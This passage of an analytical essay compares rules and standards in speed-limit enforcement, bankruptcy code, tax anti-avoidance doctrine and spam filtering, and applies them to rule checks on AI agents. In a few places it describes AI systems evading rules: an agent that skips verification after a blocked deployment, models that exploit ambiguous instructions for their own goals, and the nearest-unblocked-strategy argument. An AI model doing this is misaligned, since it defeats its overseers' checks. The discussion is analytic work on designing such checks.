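Kaplow separates the question of whether a law gets its content before people act or afterwards from the question of how detailed it is. A rule can be as complex as any standard, although people often describe rules as simple and crude and standards as subtle. Montana could have published a table of speeds for every combination of road width, surface, visibility and vehicle weight, and it would still have been a rule. A standard can also be simple, if it tells the judge to consider only visibility. When critics compare a single number with an open-ended standard and find the number overinclusive, part of their complaint is just that it lacks detail.

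This correction is useful, and it bears on the usual criticism of rule checks for agents, since a developer can always add conditions. But added detail only helps up to a point. Each condition takes more work to write, the table can only cover combinations its author thought of, and open texture affects the terms in a long table as much as those on a short sign.

The simple formula also leaves out mistakes. Suppose the rule's mistakes, stopping harmless drivers or letting dangerous ones through, cost an average of 2 per use, and the standard makes none. Each use of the rule then costs 3, and the break-even point moves from 30 uses to 90. If the mistakes cost 3 per use, the rule never breaks even, however often people apply it. Assuming no mistakes is far too generous to the standard, since 190 officers would each use their own judgement, but the example still shows why frequent use alone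 can't justify a rule. An agent may trigger the same check thousands of times a day, which favours a rule only if the check is usually right.

### Fifty-two programs for one drive

Kaplow assumes that applying a rule takes little effort because its content is already settled. That is roughly true for a human officer with a radar gun, but it turned out to be much less true for people who had to write a program to do the officer's job.

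Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented the experiment as *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* at a robotics law conference in 2013. They used a sensor to record a car's speed over an hour-long commute. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, they asked 52 programmers to automate enforcement of the speed limits. Each programmer worked alone to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. All of them had exact figures for the car's speed and the limit. Some programs issued no tickets, while another issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

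The programmers agreed that 58 is more than 55, but they had to decide other things that the speed limit leaves open. One was what to count as a single offence, since a police officer sees a speeding car once and writes one ticket, but a sensor produces a continuous stream of readings. Another was whether to enforce the letter of the law, with a ticket for every excess, or its intent, with some tolerance for small ones. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) gives this choice as an example of the assumptions behind the spread in their results. Officers usually allow a few miles per hour over the limit, although the sign doesn't mention it. Some tolerance was also practical because the car exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to it.

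These choices can change the number of tickets from 300 to none, as an invented drive shows. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second for an hour, and 300 of the 3,600 readings are above the limit. Those 300 fall into 12 separate stretches. The car goes more than 5 miles per hour over the limit in two of the stretches, and never more than 10 over. A program that tickets every reading issues 300 tickets. One that tickets every stretch issues 12, or 2 if it allows 5 miles per hour of leeway, or none if it allows 10. Somebody also has to decide whether one second at the legal speed ends a stretch, and whether a driver who speeds across the boundary between two limits has committed one offence or two.

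Rules for agents have the same problem as traffic rules. A rule might require an agent to get approval before it deletes more than ten files. If the agent runs one command that removes a folder of 300 files, one program checking the rule will count one deletion and another will count 300, and both will be applying the rule as written.

The experiment is some evidence that numbers don't make a rule precise. It is weaker evidence that numerical rules are hopeless, because someone could have answered most of these questions in a paragraph before the programmers began. Shay and her colleagues recommended a body to set standards for automated enforcement, and they wanted the programs open to inspection. Whether to tolerate 5 miles per hour over the limit is a policy question, but in the experiment programmers untrained in law answered it by default. According to Robohub, the results pointed to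 a need for someone with real rule-making authority to answer it.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and she said she would if she could build in an exception for herself.

### Turning a bankruptcy law into a questionnaire

*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether having a lawyer on the team solves this problem, using 15 teams and a few clauses of the United States Bankruptcy Code. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a web page where people could answer questions about their debts and find out whether the clauses applied.

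The researchers chose a text that was part rule and part standard. It lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, family support payments such as child support, and student loans. Courts agree that they must assess each type of debt separately, which is a settled rule. But bankruptcy can cancel student loans if repayment would cause "undue hardship", which is a standard. Most courts apply it using the Brunner test. The debtor must show that repayment would make even a "minimal" standard of living impossible, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that he or she has tried in good faith to repay. Other courts consider all the circumstances, which is more lenient.

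The rule caused more trouble than the legal literature would suggest. Only two of the 15 tools gave correct and complete advice on all three types of debt. Several teams of computer scientists read the clauses as linked and concluded that a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan. In one recorded session, a participant said that this didn't seem right but was what the text seemed to mean. Other tools stopped asking questions once a user reported child support, so they never told users who also had student loans about the exception.

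One of the six teams with a law student built a correct tool, as did one of the nine teams without, but that is too few teams to tell reliably whether lawyers help. In the recordings, several law students explained the law correctly but then wrote it down as an outline or flowchart that didn't cover a person with two kinds of debt. The computer scientists treated the outline as the specification and filled the gaps with guesses. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student kept returning to the text with the programmer, learned roughly how the program worked, and ended up writing the instructions as a series of if-and-else conditions.

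None of the teams without a lawyer recognised that the standard, "undue hardship", needed interpretation. Six repeated the phrase and left users to decide whether it applied to them. Two borrowed a definition about employers from disability law. One dropped the exception, so its tool told everyone that bankruptcy could not cancel their student loans.

All six law students saw the difficulty. One referred users to a lawyer, and the other five made the test stricter so that a computer could apply it. Many replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people whose incomes were above it. One tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, but judges have allowed debtors more than that, including a television or a pet.

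These law students had turned a standard into a rule by choosing an income threshold. The threshold took less work to apply than the standard, as Kaplow would predict, but it was also harsher, and no legislature or court had decided that it should be. People who write rules for agents face the same temptation whenever the thing they care about is hard to test and something close to it is easy to test. A developer who worries about annoying users, however, could easily choose a threshold that is too loose rather than too strict.

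Few of the participants saw how much was wrong. Of the 19 computer scientists, 15 were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases. None of the six law students would have allowed this, though four would have put their tool on a public advice website.

Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to companies with large budgets and years of experience, such as the makers of tax software. The participants were students or recent graduates who had one afternoon, and they did the work in 2021, before chatbots could compare a flowchart with a statute. A current team would probably catch the student-loan loophole. It is less clear that it would notice the poverty line, since that would not stop the program from running.

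### A different speed limit for every driver

So far, machines have only made it easier to apply rules that people wrote. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argue that machines will free lawmakers from having to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would state a general goal, such as safe and efficient roads. A system trained on large amounts of data would work out what the goal requires in each situation, then tell each person exactly what to do. Casey and Niblett call such an instruction a microdirective. In Stanko's Camaro, a dashboard display might have shown a limit of 78 mph on the straight and 61 mph before the hill.

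This resembles a standard for the lawmaker, who doesn't have to write out the cases, but it is a rule for the driver, who has the number before he acts. In Kaplow's terms, it would cost as little to write as a standard and as little to use as a rule, once somebody had paid for the system. It would also have answered the Montana court's complaints about notice and consistency, because Stanko would have known his limit and 190 officers would have enforced the same one.

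But the system cannot determine the right speed from crash data alone. A lower speed prevents some injuries but makes everyone's trips longer, so the system needs a figure for how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to prevent one injury. The Montana legislature had never set that figure, which left the decision to police officers and juries. A microdirective would leave it to whoever sets the system's objective, and the experiments with speeding tickets and bankruptcy clauses suggest that those people may not notice they are making policy. If the legislature openly chose the figure, this objection would be much weaker. The figure would still only approximate what people want from their roads, so it could give the wrong result, as the speed limit does.

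A driver would also find it hard to contest a speed limit that applied only to him and only for ten seconds. A system that learns from past decisions may also keep repeating them after people's views have changed. In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, Crootof (2019) calls this danger lock-in.

### Giving a standard to the machine

John Nay, a legal scholar who also runs an AI investment firm, wants the machine to follow the standard itself. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) describes an AI that manages a woman's retirement savings. She tells it to maximise her expected wealth, and it takes enormous risks. Its designers then tell it to maximise the probability that she has a comfortable minimum, and it makes her rich in assets she can't sell without crashing their price. Each instruction fails in a way its author hadn't anticipated. Nay proposes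 that she also ask the AI to act as her fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to serve another person's interests. Courts have applied that duty to a vast number of situations, and a model that has learned from their opinions could draw on them all.

Nay argues in *Law Informs Code* (2023) that nobody can write if-then rules for every situation an AI will meet, just as the parties to a contract can't foresee everything that may happen. Lawyers deal with this through standards, which carry over to new situations better than rules do. Nay also cites the speeding experiment as evidence that even simple rules become indeterminate when people try to program them.

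He concludes that Kaplow's balance of costs "is flipped" for AI. Standards have a high initial cost, because a model has to learn them from a great deal of data, but a low cost per use. In the formula, a standard might cost 150 to install and 0.5 per use, against 100 and 1 for a rule. The standard then has the lower total cost after 100 uses, so heavy use favours the standard instead of the rule.

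Taken literally, the claim about cost per use is doubtful, because comparing two numbers costs almost nothing and calling a language model costs more. The claim makes better sense if the cost of a rule includes amending it as new cases turn up. It is then plausible for rules governing an agent that does many different things, but much less so for a cap on daily payments, which seldom needs amending.

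Even a milder version of the claim would matter. If a language model cut the cost of applying the standard in the earlier example from 4 to 1.5, the rule would need 180 uses to break even instead of 30. If it cut the cost to 1, the same as the rule's, the rule would never break even on these costs. The argument for rules would then depend on whether the rule or the standard leads to fewer bad mistakes, and on whether people can predict the result.

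Nay tested whether models understand fiduciary duty by turning court opinions into thousands of questions. OpenAI's newest model in January 2023 answered 78% correctly, its predecessor 73%, and a model from 2020 only 27%, which was worse than guessing. He took the trend as a sign that understanding would keep improving with general ability. His inference seems reasonable given how much models have improved since, and researchers have tested newer ones directly on rules and standards. The 78% is hard to translate into an error rate for an agent. Court cases are unusually difficult, so a model might do better on everyday decisions, but answering a question about someone else's conduct is easier than behaving well when managing money.

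Nay's account has a difficulty that better models would not remove. He values legal standards partly because any dispute about them ends with a human decision in court. Yet he also counts it as an advantage that an AI can learn a standard from past cases and apply it at once, without a court to settle its meaning. When an agent meets a situation unlike any in those cases, the model's answer is the only one available before the agent acts. Two well-designed models, or one model given two differently worded instructions, could give different answers, much as two of Montana's officers could. Stanko could contest his ticket before two juries and a supreme court. Someone whose agent has wired away her savings can also go to court, but only after the money has gone. Having the agent refer doubtful cases to a person first would help, but it would bring back much of the cost per use that the model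 was supposed to save.

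## Tax rules and the people who search for ways around them

Tax officials deal all the time with people like the ice-cream seller who screws a brass plate to his van only after reading the exception for memorials. Few drivers on Highway 200 had studied Montana's speed statute, and few people plan a walk in the park around the definition of a vehicle, but taxpayers can read the rules, hire experts to read them more closely, and arrange their affairs to owe as little tax as the wording allows.

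### Mrs Gregory's six-day company

In 1928 Mrs Gregory owned all of United Mortgage, a company that held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares at a large profit and keep the money. If United Mortgage had sold them, it would have owed tax on the profit, and she would have owed more tax when it paid her the money as a dividend.

She used an exemption for company reorganisations instead. Under the Revenue Act of 1928, a shareholder who received stock as part of a reorganisation owed no tax on receiving it. The Act defined a reorganisation to include any transfer of all or part of one corporation's assets to another, if the first corporation or its stockholders controlled the second immediately afterwards.

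On 18 September Mrs Gregory set up the Averill Corporation in Delaware. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its shares to her. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, which had done no other business, and received the Monitor shares. She sold them immediately for $133,333, subtracted $57,325 as their cost, and reported a capital gain of $76,008. The tax authorities wanted to tax her as if United Mortgage had paid her the full $133,333 as a dividend.

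Her plan met the definition because United Mortgage had transferred part of its assets, and its only stockholder controlled the company that received them. A program testing those conditions would have granted the exemption. The Board of Tax Appeals, which heard the dispute first, also granted it. The Board reasoned that the company and the transfers were real, so her purpose was irrelevant, and that such a detailed statute left little room for inference.

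On appeal, Judge Learned Hand accepted in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934) that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, writing that there is "not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". But he thought a sentence could mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress had exempted reorganisations so that tax would not stop owners from combining or dividing their businesses while their money stayed invested. The Averill Corporation had no part in running any business, so Hand ruled against Gregory.

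The Supreme Court agreed in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Justice Sutherland set Gregory's motive aside, since a real reorganisation would have been exempt even if she had carried it out only to save tax. He looked at what had actually happened and found a roundabout way of handing some shares to their owner. He wrote that granting the exemption would "exalt artifice above reality".

Sutherland conceded that Mrs Gregory had followed the terms of Congress's own definition of reorganization. That makes the decision harder to read as ordinary interpretation, even though he took "plan of reorganization" to mean a plan to reorganise a business. Unlike Fuller's sleeping passenger, who broke a rule without harming its purpose, Mrs Gregory designed her transaction to comply with a rule while defeating its purpose.

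### Why rare errors stop being rare

The legal scholar David Weisbach explained in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) why tax law in particular needs this kind of backstop. His argument starts from the same premise as Kaplow's cost model. Rules are expensive to write, so drafters have good reason to neglect rare transactions, and they get some of them wrong as a result. In most fields these errors do little harm.

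Taxpayers can choose their transactions after reading the rules. If a rule taxes an unusual transaction too lightly, people will make that transaction to save tax, and it will stop being rare. A legislature that relies on rules alone must then write provisions for transactions that nobody would otherwise make. These provisions make the tax code longer for everyone, and each has edge cases that advisers can study for new ways to avoid tax.

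Weisbach proposes keeping the rules simple and adding an anti-avoidance or anti-abuse standard, which lets officials and courts refuse a benefit that fits the words of the rules but defeats their purpose. If the standard works, searching the rules for errors is no longer profitable, peculiar transactions become rare again, and nobody has to write rules for them.

Suppose a tax code covers 10,000 possible transactions and mistakenly charges far too little on 10 of them. Someone who picks a transaction without thinking about tax hits one of these errors once in 1,000 times, while someone who compares the tax on all 10,000 and takes the lowest hits one every time. Most searches fall in between. The table gives the chance of finding an error by comparing a given number of randomly chosen transactions, before and after the legislature corrects nine of the ten errors.

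| Transactions compared | Ten errors in the code | One error left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Correcting nine of the ten errors makes taxpayers ten times less likely to hit one by accident, but it doesn't hinder a taxpayer who compares every option, because one error is enough. Searching costs money, so the middle rows, where the corrections help a good deal, are probably more realistic. But an adviser who finds the last error can sell it to a thousand clients, so the search has to succeed only once for all of them.

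An average error rate measured on ordinary taxpayers would miss this. Suppose 990 people ignore tax when they choose a transaction and another 10 compare the tax on every option. If the tax code contains ten errors, the 990 hit about one error in total, while the 10 hit ten. Testing a rule check on an agent's ordinary work has the same weakness if the agent, or an attacker steering it, later looks for a way around the check.

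Weisbach's argument depends on the standard identifying the ten bad transactions better than the rules do, and on it not deterring people from many of the other 9,990. Most critics of such standards focus on the deterrence.

### The economic substance test

American courts developed *Gregory* into what they call the economic substance doctrine, and Congress put it into the tax code in 2010 as section 7701(o). A House committee report from that year gives a reason very close to Weisbach's, that rules alone cannot efficiently settle "every conceivable transaction that might be devised". Under the section, a transaction has economic substance only if it meets two conditions:

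- it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax;
- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, again apart from federal income tax.

Mrs Gregory's six-day company would fail at least the condition about purpose.

Congress also added a penalty, normally 20% of the unpaid tax but 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. *Codified Economic Substance* (Hodes and Silva, 2026) explains that liability for the 40% penalty is strict, so an honest belief that the scheme was lawful is no defence.

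The penalty matters because a refusal alone costs so little. Suppose a scheme would save 100 in tax, and the chance that the government detects and defeats it is q. Without a penalty, a defeated taxpayer just pays the 100 she owed all along, so apart from fees and interest the scheme is worth trying whenever q is below 1. With a 40% penalty, her expected gain is

100(1 − q) − 40q = 100 − 140q

which is negative once q is above about 71%. With a 20% penalty the figure is 83%. Many schemes have a better chance than that of escaping notice, so the penalty probably deters less than its size suggests.

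### When the test applies

The two conditions apply only when the doctrine "is relevant" to a transaction, and Congress told courts to decide relevance as if it had never passed the section. But no earlier court had used the word "relevant" in deciding whether to apply the doctrine.

The US Tax Court first addressed the question in November 2025, in *Patel v. Commissioner*. Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) reports that the court held relevance to be separate from the two conditions, so a transaction could fail both and still keep its tax benefit. The court also held that taxpayers can get the lower penalty only if they disclose the transaction when they file the return. Bloomberg Tax's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the court upheld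 40% penalties against Curtis Kadau, the owner of a metal coating business. He had used microcaptive insurance, in which a business buys cover from a small insurer under the same ownership.

A much larger case, *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America*, reached the Tenth Circuit appeals court in April 2026. Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, had built a plan called Project Soy around a gap in a 2017 tax law, and the final version was the sixteenth. A foreign company could count as American-controlled under the law, yet its income escaped certain taxes if no American shareholder actually owned it on the last day of the tax year. Over four days in December 2018, Liberty Global took three steps that created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper in a Belgian subsidiary. It then sold its interest in the subsidiary to its own British parent, treated the $2.4 billion gain as a dividend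 because of those earnings, and claimed a deduction for the full amount of the gain.

The Treasury had tried to close the gap with a retroactive regulation in 2019, but the trial court held it invalid because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation. The government then had to rely on the standard. Liberty Global admitted that its first three steps met neither condition, and argued only that the doctrine was not relevant to transactions that followed the code's words.

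The court ruled against the company by two votes to one. The majority held that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers use the code mechanically to get "a benefit not intended by Congress". It considered whether relevance is a separate question, as the Tax Court held in *Patel*, to be a distraction in this case. In August 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, though three of its twelve judges voted to. The exact meaning of "relevant" therefore remains unsettled, but nobody on either court thinks matching the words of the code is always enough.

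Liberty Global also argued that some of its steps, such as choosing how to classify a company, were basic business transactions and that the doctrine could not apply to them. The majority considered the four steps together because section 7701(o) treats a series of transactions as one. It said that otherwise advisers would quickly learn to protect a scheme by including some ordinary steps. A rule check that tests one tool call at a time has the same problem when an agent moves a directory into the project folder before deleting it.

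### Predictability and official discretion

The dissenting judge, Allison Eid, thought the majority had given the government "a blank check" to attack any transaction it disliked. She would apply the doctrine only where the words of a tax provision depend on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive. Whether someone suffered a "loss", for instance, depends on whether that person is actually poorer. The rules on a company's choice of tax classification depend on neither, because Congress and the Treasury allow that choice for convenience.

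Her best examples are provisions that Congress wrote to make people act for tax reasons. A company may buy tax credits that support clean energy for no reason other than tax. A test that requires some other purpose would penalize the company for doing what Congress wanted. The majority accepts that Congress can grant a benefit to transactions with no economic substance, and says the doctrine doesn't apply when it does. This resolves clear cases like the energy credits. But when Congress didn't foresee a transaction, a judge has to work out what Congress would have wanted, and judges can disagree.

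Eid's test would be easier to predict, but it would also let advisers search for provisions whose words don't mention economic reality and build schemes from them. Project Soy was such a scheme on her reading, and she would have ruled for the company.

Business groups also complained about fair notice. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* summarises a brief in which the American Forest & Paper Association argued that taxpayers who rely in good faith on express provisions cannot anticipate that a court will recharacterise their transactions, and that they face strict penalties when it does. The Montana court accepted a similar complaint about speed, but the cases differ because a driver has to choose some speed, while nobody has to create a company for six days or earnings that exist only on paper. A taxpayer with a solid business reason for each step is in little danger.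 The objection is stronger when a real business plan includes some steps that only save tax, and the lack of a good-faith defence strengthens it further.

The discretion of tax officials is a separate worry. For years the Internal Revenue Service had internal procedures limiting when its examiners could invoke section 7701(o), but it relaxed them in 2022. The tax lawyers Hani and Tebbs argue that these safeguards had made the law workable and that using it more vigorously now strains its text. Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026) quotes Tyler Martinez of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, who expects the agency to become more aggressive. Martinez and Tebbs had both worked on briefs supporting Liberty Global, but their concern is reasonable. Courts make the final decision on whether the doctrine applies, but in this case the appeal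 decision came more than seven years after the transaction, and many taxpayers would settle sooner.

Restoring the internal approvals would answer much of this objection without changing the law. Publishing an exact boundary for the standard would answer more of it, but advisers would then search that boundary for errors, as they search the rest of the tax code.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

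Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made essentially the same argument about capable AI systems in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the reference site Arbital. He considers an AI whose decision criterion ranks plan X highest. Its designers dislike X and add a penalty that they believe excludes all plans like X. The AI may then choose X′, the plan most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty.

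Suppose plan X scores 100 on the AI's criterion, X′ scores 99, and the intended plan scores 60. If the designers penalise X, the AI moves to X′. They would have to find and penalise every bad plan that scores above 60 before the AI chose the one they wanted. Yudkowsky's example comes from early proposals to build AIs that produce human happiness. Such an AI might give everyone heroin. If its designers forbid heroin, it could turn to a different drug, and if they forbid drugs, to electrodes in the brain. *Nearest unblocked strategy* treats this as a series of rounds in which the designers keep patching the last bad result.

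The argument assumes that the AI is trying to get the highest score on a fixed criterion, and that the penalty removes some plans without changing what made them attractive. Mrs Gregory's case fits these assumptions well. If Congress had outlawed companies that last less than a week, she would still have wanted her $133,333 at the lowest tax, and could have kept Averill open for a month. The argument also assumes that there are many plans close to X and that the AI can find them. It does not require the AI to dislike its designers or want to break rules.

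That last assumption makes early tests misleading. In the table of tax errors, someone who compares 100 transactions has a 1% chance of finding a single remaining error, while someone who compares 5,000 has a 50% chance. The same patched rule may therefore work for months with one model and fail with a more capable successor.

An agent that cared about the rule's purpose would take a block on deleting a directory as a sign that somebody wanted the files kept, and would ask before trying another route. Developers train the language models behind current agents to follow instructions and respect what users want, so these agents may be much less single-minded than Yudkowsky's AI. Even so, the coding agent that retried a failed deployment with a flag to skip verification behaved as he would predict. A blocked agent usually loses nothing by trying again, like a taxpayer who faces no penalty.

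Jio Choi, Mohit Bansal and Elias Stengel-Eskin tested this behaviour more directly in experiments published in 2025. They gave language models a goal and then an ambiguous instruction from a user whose wishes conflicted with that goal. In an invented example of the same kind, a model whose goal is to keep as many files as possible is asked to "delete some of your files to make room". The user obviously wants a useful amount of space, but deleting two tiny files would satisfy the literal request. The researchers found that the stronger models could recognise such ambiguities and often chose the reading that served their own goal. When they did, they commonly reasoned explicitly about both the ambiguity and the conflict.

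The experiments show that models from 2025 could already read an instruction much as Mrs Gregory's advisers read the Revenue Act. They are weaker evidence about how often agents do this in ordinary work, because the researchers gave the models the conflicting goal. But developers sometimes create such a conflict unintentionally. For example, an agent told to finish a deployment by noon has a reason to read "run the tests first" as narrowly as it can.

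## SpamAssassin's written rules against spam

Spam leaves a much fuller record than tax schemes do. Tax advisers search for gaps in private, and outsiders usually learn of a scheme only when it reaches a court. With spam, archives hold millions of junk emails from the 1990s onwards, and anyone can still download old versions of the filters written to stop them, so researchers can check what spammers did after each new set of rules came out. Most of this research uses SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that relies heavily on written rules.

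### Scoring a message

SpamAssassin tests each email against several hundred rules, each with a score. It adds up the scores of the rules that match and marks the email as spam if the total reaches a threshold, by default 5.0. One bad rule therefore does less damage than it would in a check that blocks an action when any one condition holds.

Suppose an email reads "Dear friend, our new pillow is 100% guaranteed to help you sleep." It matches two patterns in SpamAssassin's *20 phrases*, a file of rules about wording. One requires the text to start with "Dear friend" and the other requires "100% guaranteed" anywhere, and both ignore capitals. The SpamAssassin score file gives them 2.683 and 2.699 points. If nothing else matches, the total is

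2.683 + 2.699 = 5.382

and the email goes to the spam folder. The spammer can fix this by adding one letter. The first pattern matches only if the word ends after "friend", so "Dear friends" scores nothing and the total drops to 2.699. Meanwhile, a choirmaster who writes "Dear friend, your seat on Saturday is 100% guaranteed" scores 5.382 and loses his email.

Those scores apply when SpamAssassin uses only its written rules. It can also look up the sender on network lists and run a learned filter, so the SpamAssassin manual allows four scores per rule, one for each combination. With the learned filter on and the network lists off, the two phrases score only 4.281 points together, and the email gets through unless the learned filter adds points.

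People write the patterns, but a learning algorithm set most of the scores by testing the rules on large collections of sorted mail. The target was about one false positive in 2,500 legitimate emails because, according to SpamAssassin's notes on thresholds, most people mind losing a real email much more than seeing a spam.

An average like that hides large differences between users. SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* calls the default threshold "quite aggressive" and suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for internet providers, either of which would let the pillow advertisement through. It also advises medical organisations to lower the scores for drug names, and mortgage brokers to lower those for debt. A rule about drug names may be accurate for most people but flag far too much of a pharmacist's legitimate mail.

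### Six releases and 2.2 million spams

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six releases of SpamAssassin on 2,223,353 spam messages. The messages came from an archive collected since 1998 at spam traps, addresses that exist only to attract junk. The researchers used only the content rules because they could not reconstruct the earlier contents of the network lists.

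| Release | Date | Rules | Added | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4.3 | October 2002 | 655 | 655 | – |
| 2.6.4 | July 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 |
| 3.0.0 | June 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 |
| 3.1.0 | June 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 |
| 3.2.0 | January 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 |
| 3.3.0 | June 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 |

The columns add up to 1,743 additions and 1,268 removals, so maintainers had removed nearly three quarters of the rules within seven years. Many of those rules had probably stopped matching current spam, though maintainers also drop rules that catch too much legitimate mail.

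For each release, the researchers counted how many of its new rules matched an average spam from each period. The count peaked around the time the release came out and then fell. The only exception was the 2009 release, which was too recent for spammers to have reacted. The rules from 2002 lasted longest.

Guerra and colleagues also worked out which of the six releases matched the most rules on each message. Release 3.2.0, which came out in January 2007, did so on more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007. They conclude that developers write rules for the spam they have already seen, and that spammers start changing their methods as soon as the rules appear.

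The drop was less serious than it sounds, because release 3.2.0 still caught nearly all of the most common kind of spam after it stopped being the best release. It was also being compared with release 3.3.0, whose developers had two more years of spam to study.

A decline also doesn't prove that spammers were reacting. Developers write rules for whatever is common at the time, and a common type of spam may fade even if no filter touches it. In one of the study's examples, spammers broke up suspicious words with invisible HTML code, a trick that became less common from the end of 2003. SpamAssassin's first rules against it appeared in release 3.0.0, in June 2004. The researchers take this as evidence that filters ended the trick, but the decline began about six months before that release. Other filters may have started the decline.

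The before-and-after figures for single techniques are more informative.

| Technique | Share of spam before the rule | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake message ID in the style of Outlook | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| HTML with no plain-text version | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 1% | 8% |
| Sending computer named after four numbers | 2% | 9% |

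Most spamming techniques became rarer after rules began to detect them, but some became more common. Of the ten growing techniques that the researchers list, five concern the name a computer gives when it connects to deliver mail. The ten that declined most mainly involve wording and formatting, which a spammer can change by editing a template or updating software. By the mid-2000s, many spammers were sending mail through hijacked computers, and they probably couldn't change the names those computers gave as easily. If so, a rule lasts longer when it tests something that is hard for spammers to change.

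Old spam also persisted. In 2010 the newest release was the best match for about 60% of messages, and older releases did better on the rest. When the researchers grouped the whole archive by which releases caught each message, they found four types:

- 41% was "classical" spam, such as undisguised advertisements for Viagra, which every release caught more often than not;
- 36% got past the three oldest releases at least 93% of the time, but the two newest caught almost all of it;
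- 12% got past nearly everything until the 2009 release, which caught all of it;
- 11% did well against all six, and even the best release caught only a third.

Most of the last type dates from before 2002. Guerra and colleagues suspect that an earlier release dealt with it and developers then stopped looking for it. They warn that a filter tuned to the newest tricks may let the old ones through again, because spam comes from many separate people, some of whom never update their software.

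When the four types are weighted by size, the 2002 release caught about 30% of the whole archive and the 2009 release caught 87%. So written rules worked as long as people kept adding new ones. But the archive contains only spam, so the study can't show how much legitimate mail each release blocked.

### Extinction, coexistence and slow change

Guerra and colleagues built on a 2006 study by Pu and Webb, who borrowed the terms "extinction" and "coexistence" from biology. A spam technique goes extinct if its share of spam falls to or near zero. It coexists with the filter if its share stays steady to the end of the study. Pu and Webb classified the techniques that 495 SpamAssassin tests detect, and found that 236 (48%) went extinct and 64 (13%) coexisted. The other 195 fluctuated too much to fit either pattern.

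Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and found 51% of techniques extinct and 31% coexisting. The results are hard to compare with Pu and Webb's because Pu and Webb never published their exact criteria. Irwin and Friedman's definition of extinction also includes techniques that were absent throughout, which probably inflates their count.

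Terry Sullivan thought that claims about how fast spam changes were exaggerated. He reported in *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), a message to the Anti-Spam Research Group's mailing list, that he and his colleagues had analysed about 2,500 spams from two and a half years. He called the pace of change "glacial". According to Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan reduced SpamAssassin's test results to two composite measures. One stayed constant over time and held 70% of the information, while the other changed and held 16%.

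Most of the messages seem to have come from one man's inbox. Juntunen (2004) told the developers of another filter that he had saved all his spam since late 2000 and that Sullivan had analysed it. But Sullivan's group found that everyone gets much the same spam, so relying on a single inbox may be less of a problem than it sounds.

Sullivan's finding is compatible with the rapid decay of individual rules. His messages date from the years when filters like SpamAssassin were just starting to spread, and Guerra and colleagues also think that spam changed more slowly before 2002. More importantly, a spammer can evade a rule with a small change. When "friend" becomes "friends", the pillow advertisement keeps 11 of its 12 words, but its score halves. Slow change in everything else helps explain how volunteers could keep up by revising the rules every year or two. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*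 (2004), an undergraduate project, found that the filter's effectiveness had barely changed over two years, even though both the filter and the spam had evolved.

### Graham counts words

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing spam rules for his own email before he gave up on them. The first rules were easy, according to *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002). Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. On collections the size of his, about 4,000 spams and 4,000 good emails, this rule would remove about 3,190 spams and 48 emails he wanted.

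The last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and each time he made the rules stricter, he lost more good mail. He compared a filter with false positives to "an acne cure that carries a risk of death". He also noticed that false positives become more dangerous as a filter improves, because people stop checking what it has caught.

Graham then let a program count words. It worked out how often each word appeared in his spam and in his good mail, and turned this into the probability that an email containing the word was spam. For a new email, the program took the 15 words whose probabilities were furthest from 50% and combined them. For two words with probabilities a and b, the formula is

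P = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

In Graham's mail "sex" had a probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. An email with both words and no other evidence gets

P = 0.9603 / (0.9603 + 0.0003) ≈ 99.97%

The formula assumes that spam and good mail are equally common and that words occur independently of each other. The second assumption is wrong, since emails containing "sexy" are more likely than most to also contain "sex". This makes the resulting probabilities too extreme, but that matters little if the filter only checks whether they exceed Graham's cut-off of 90%.

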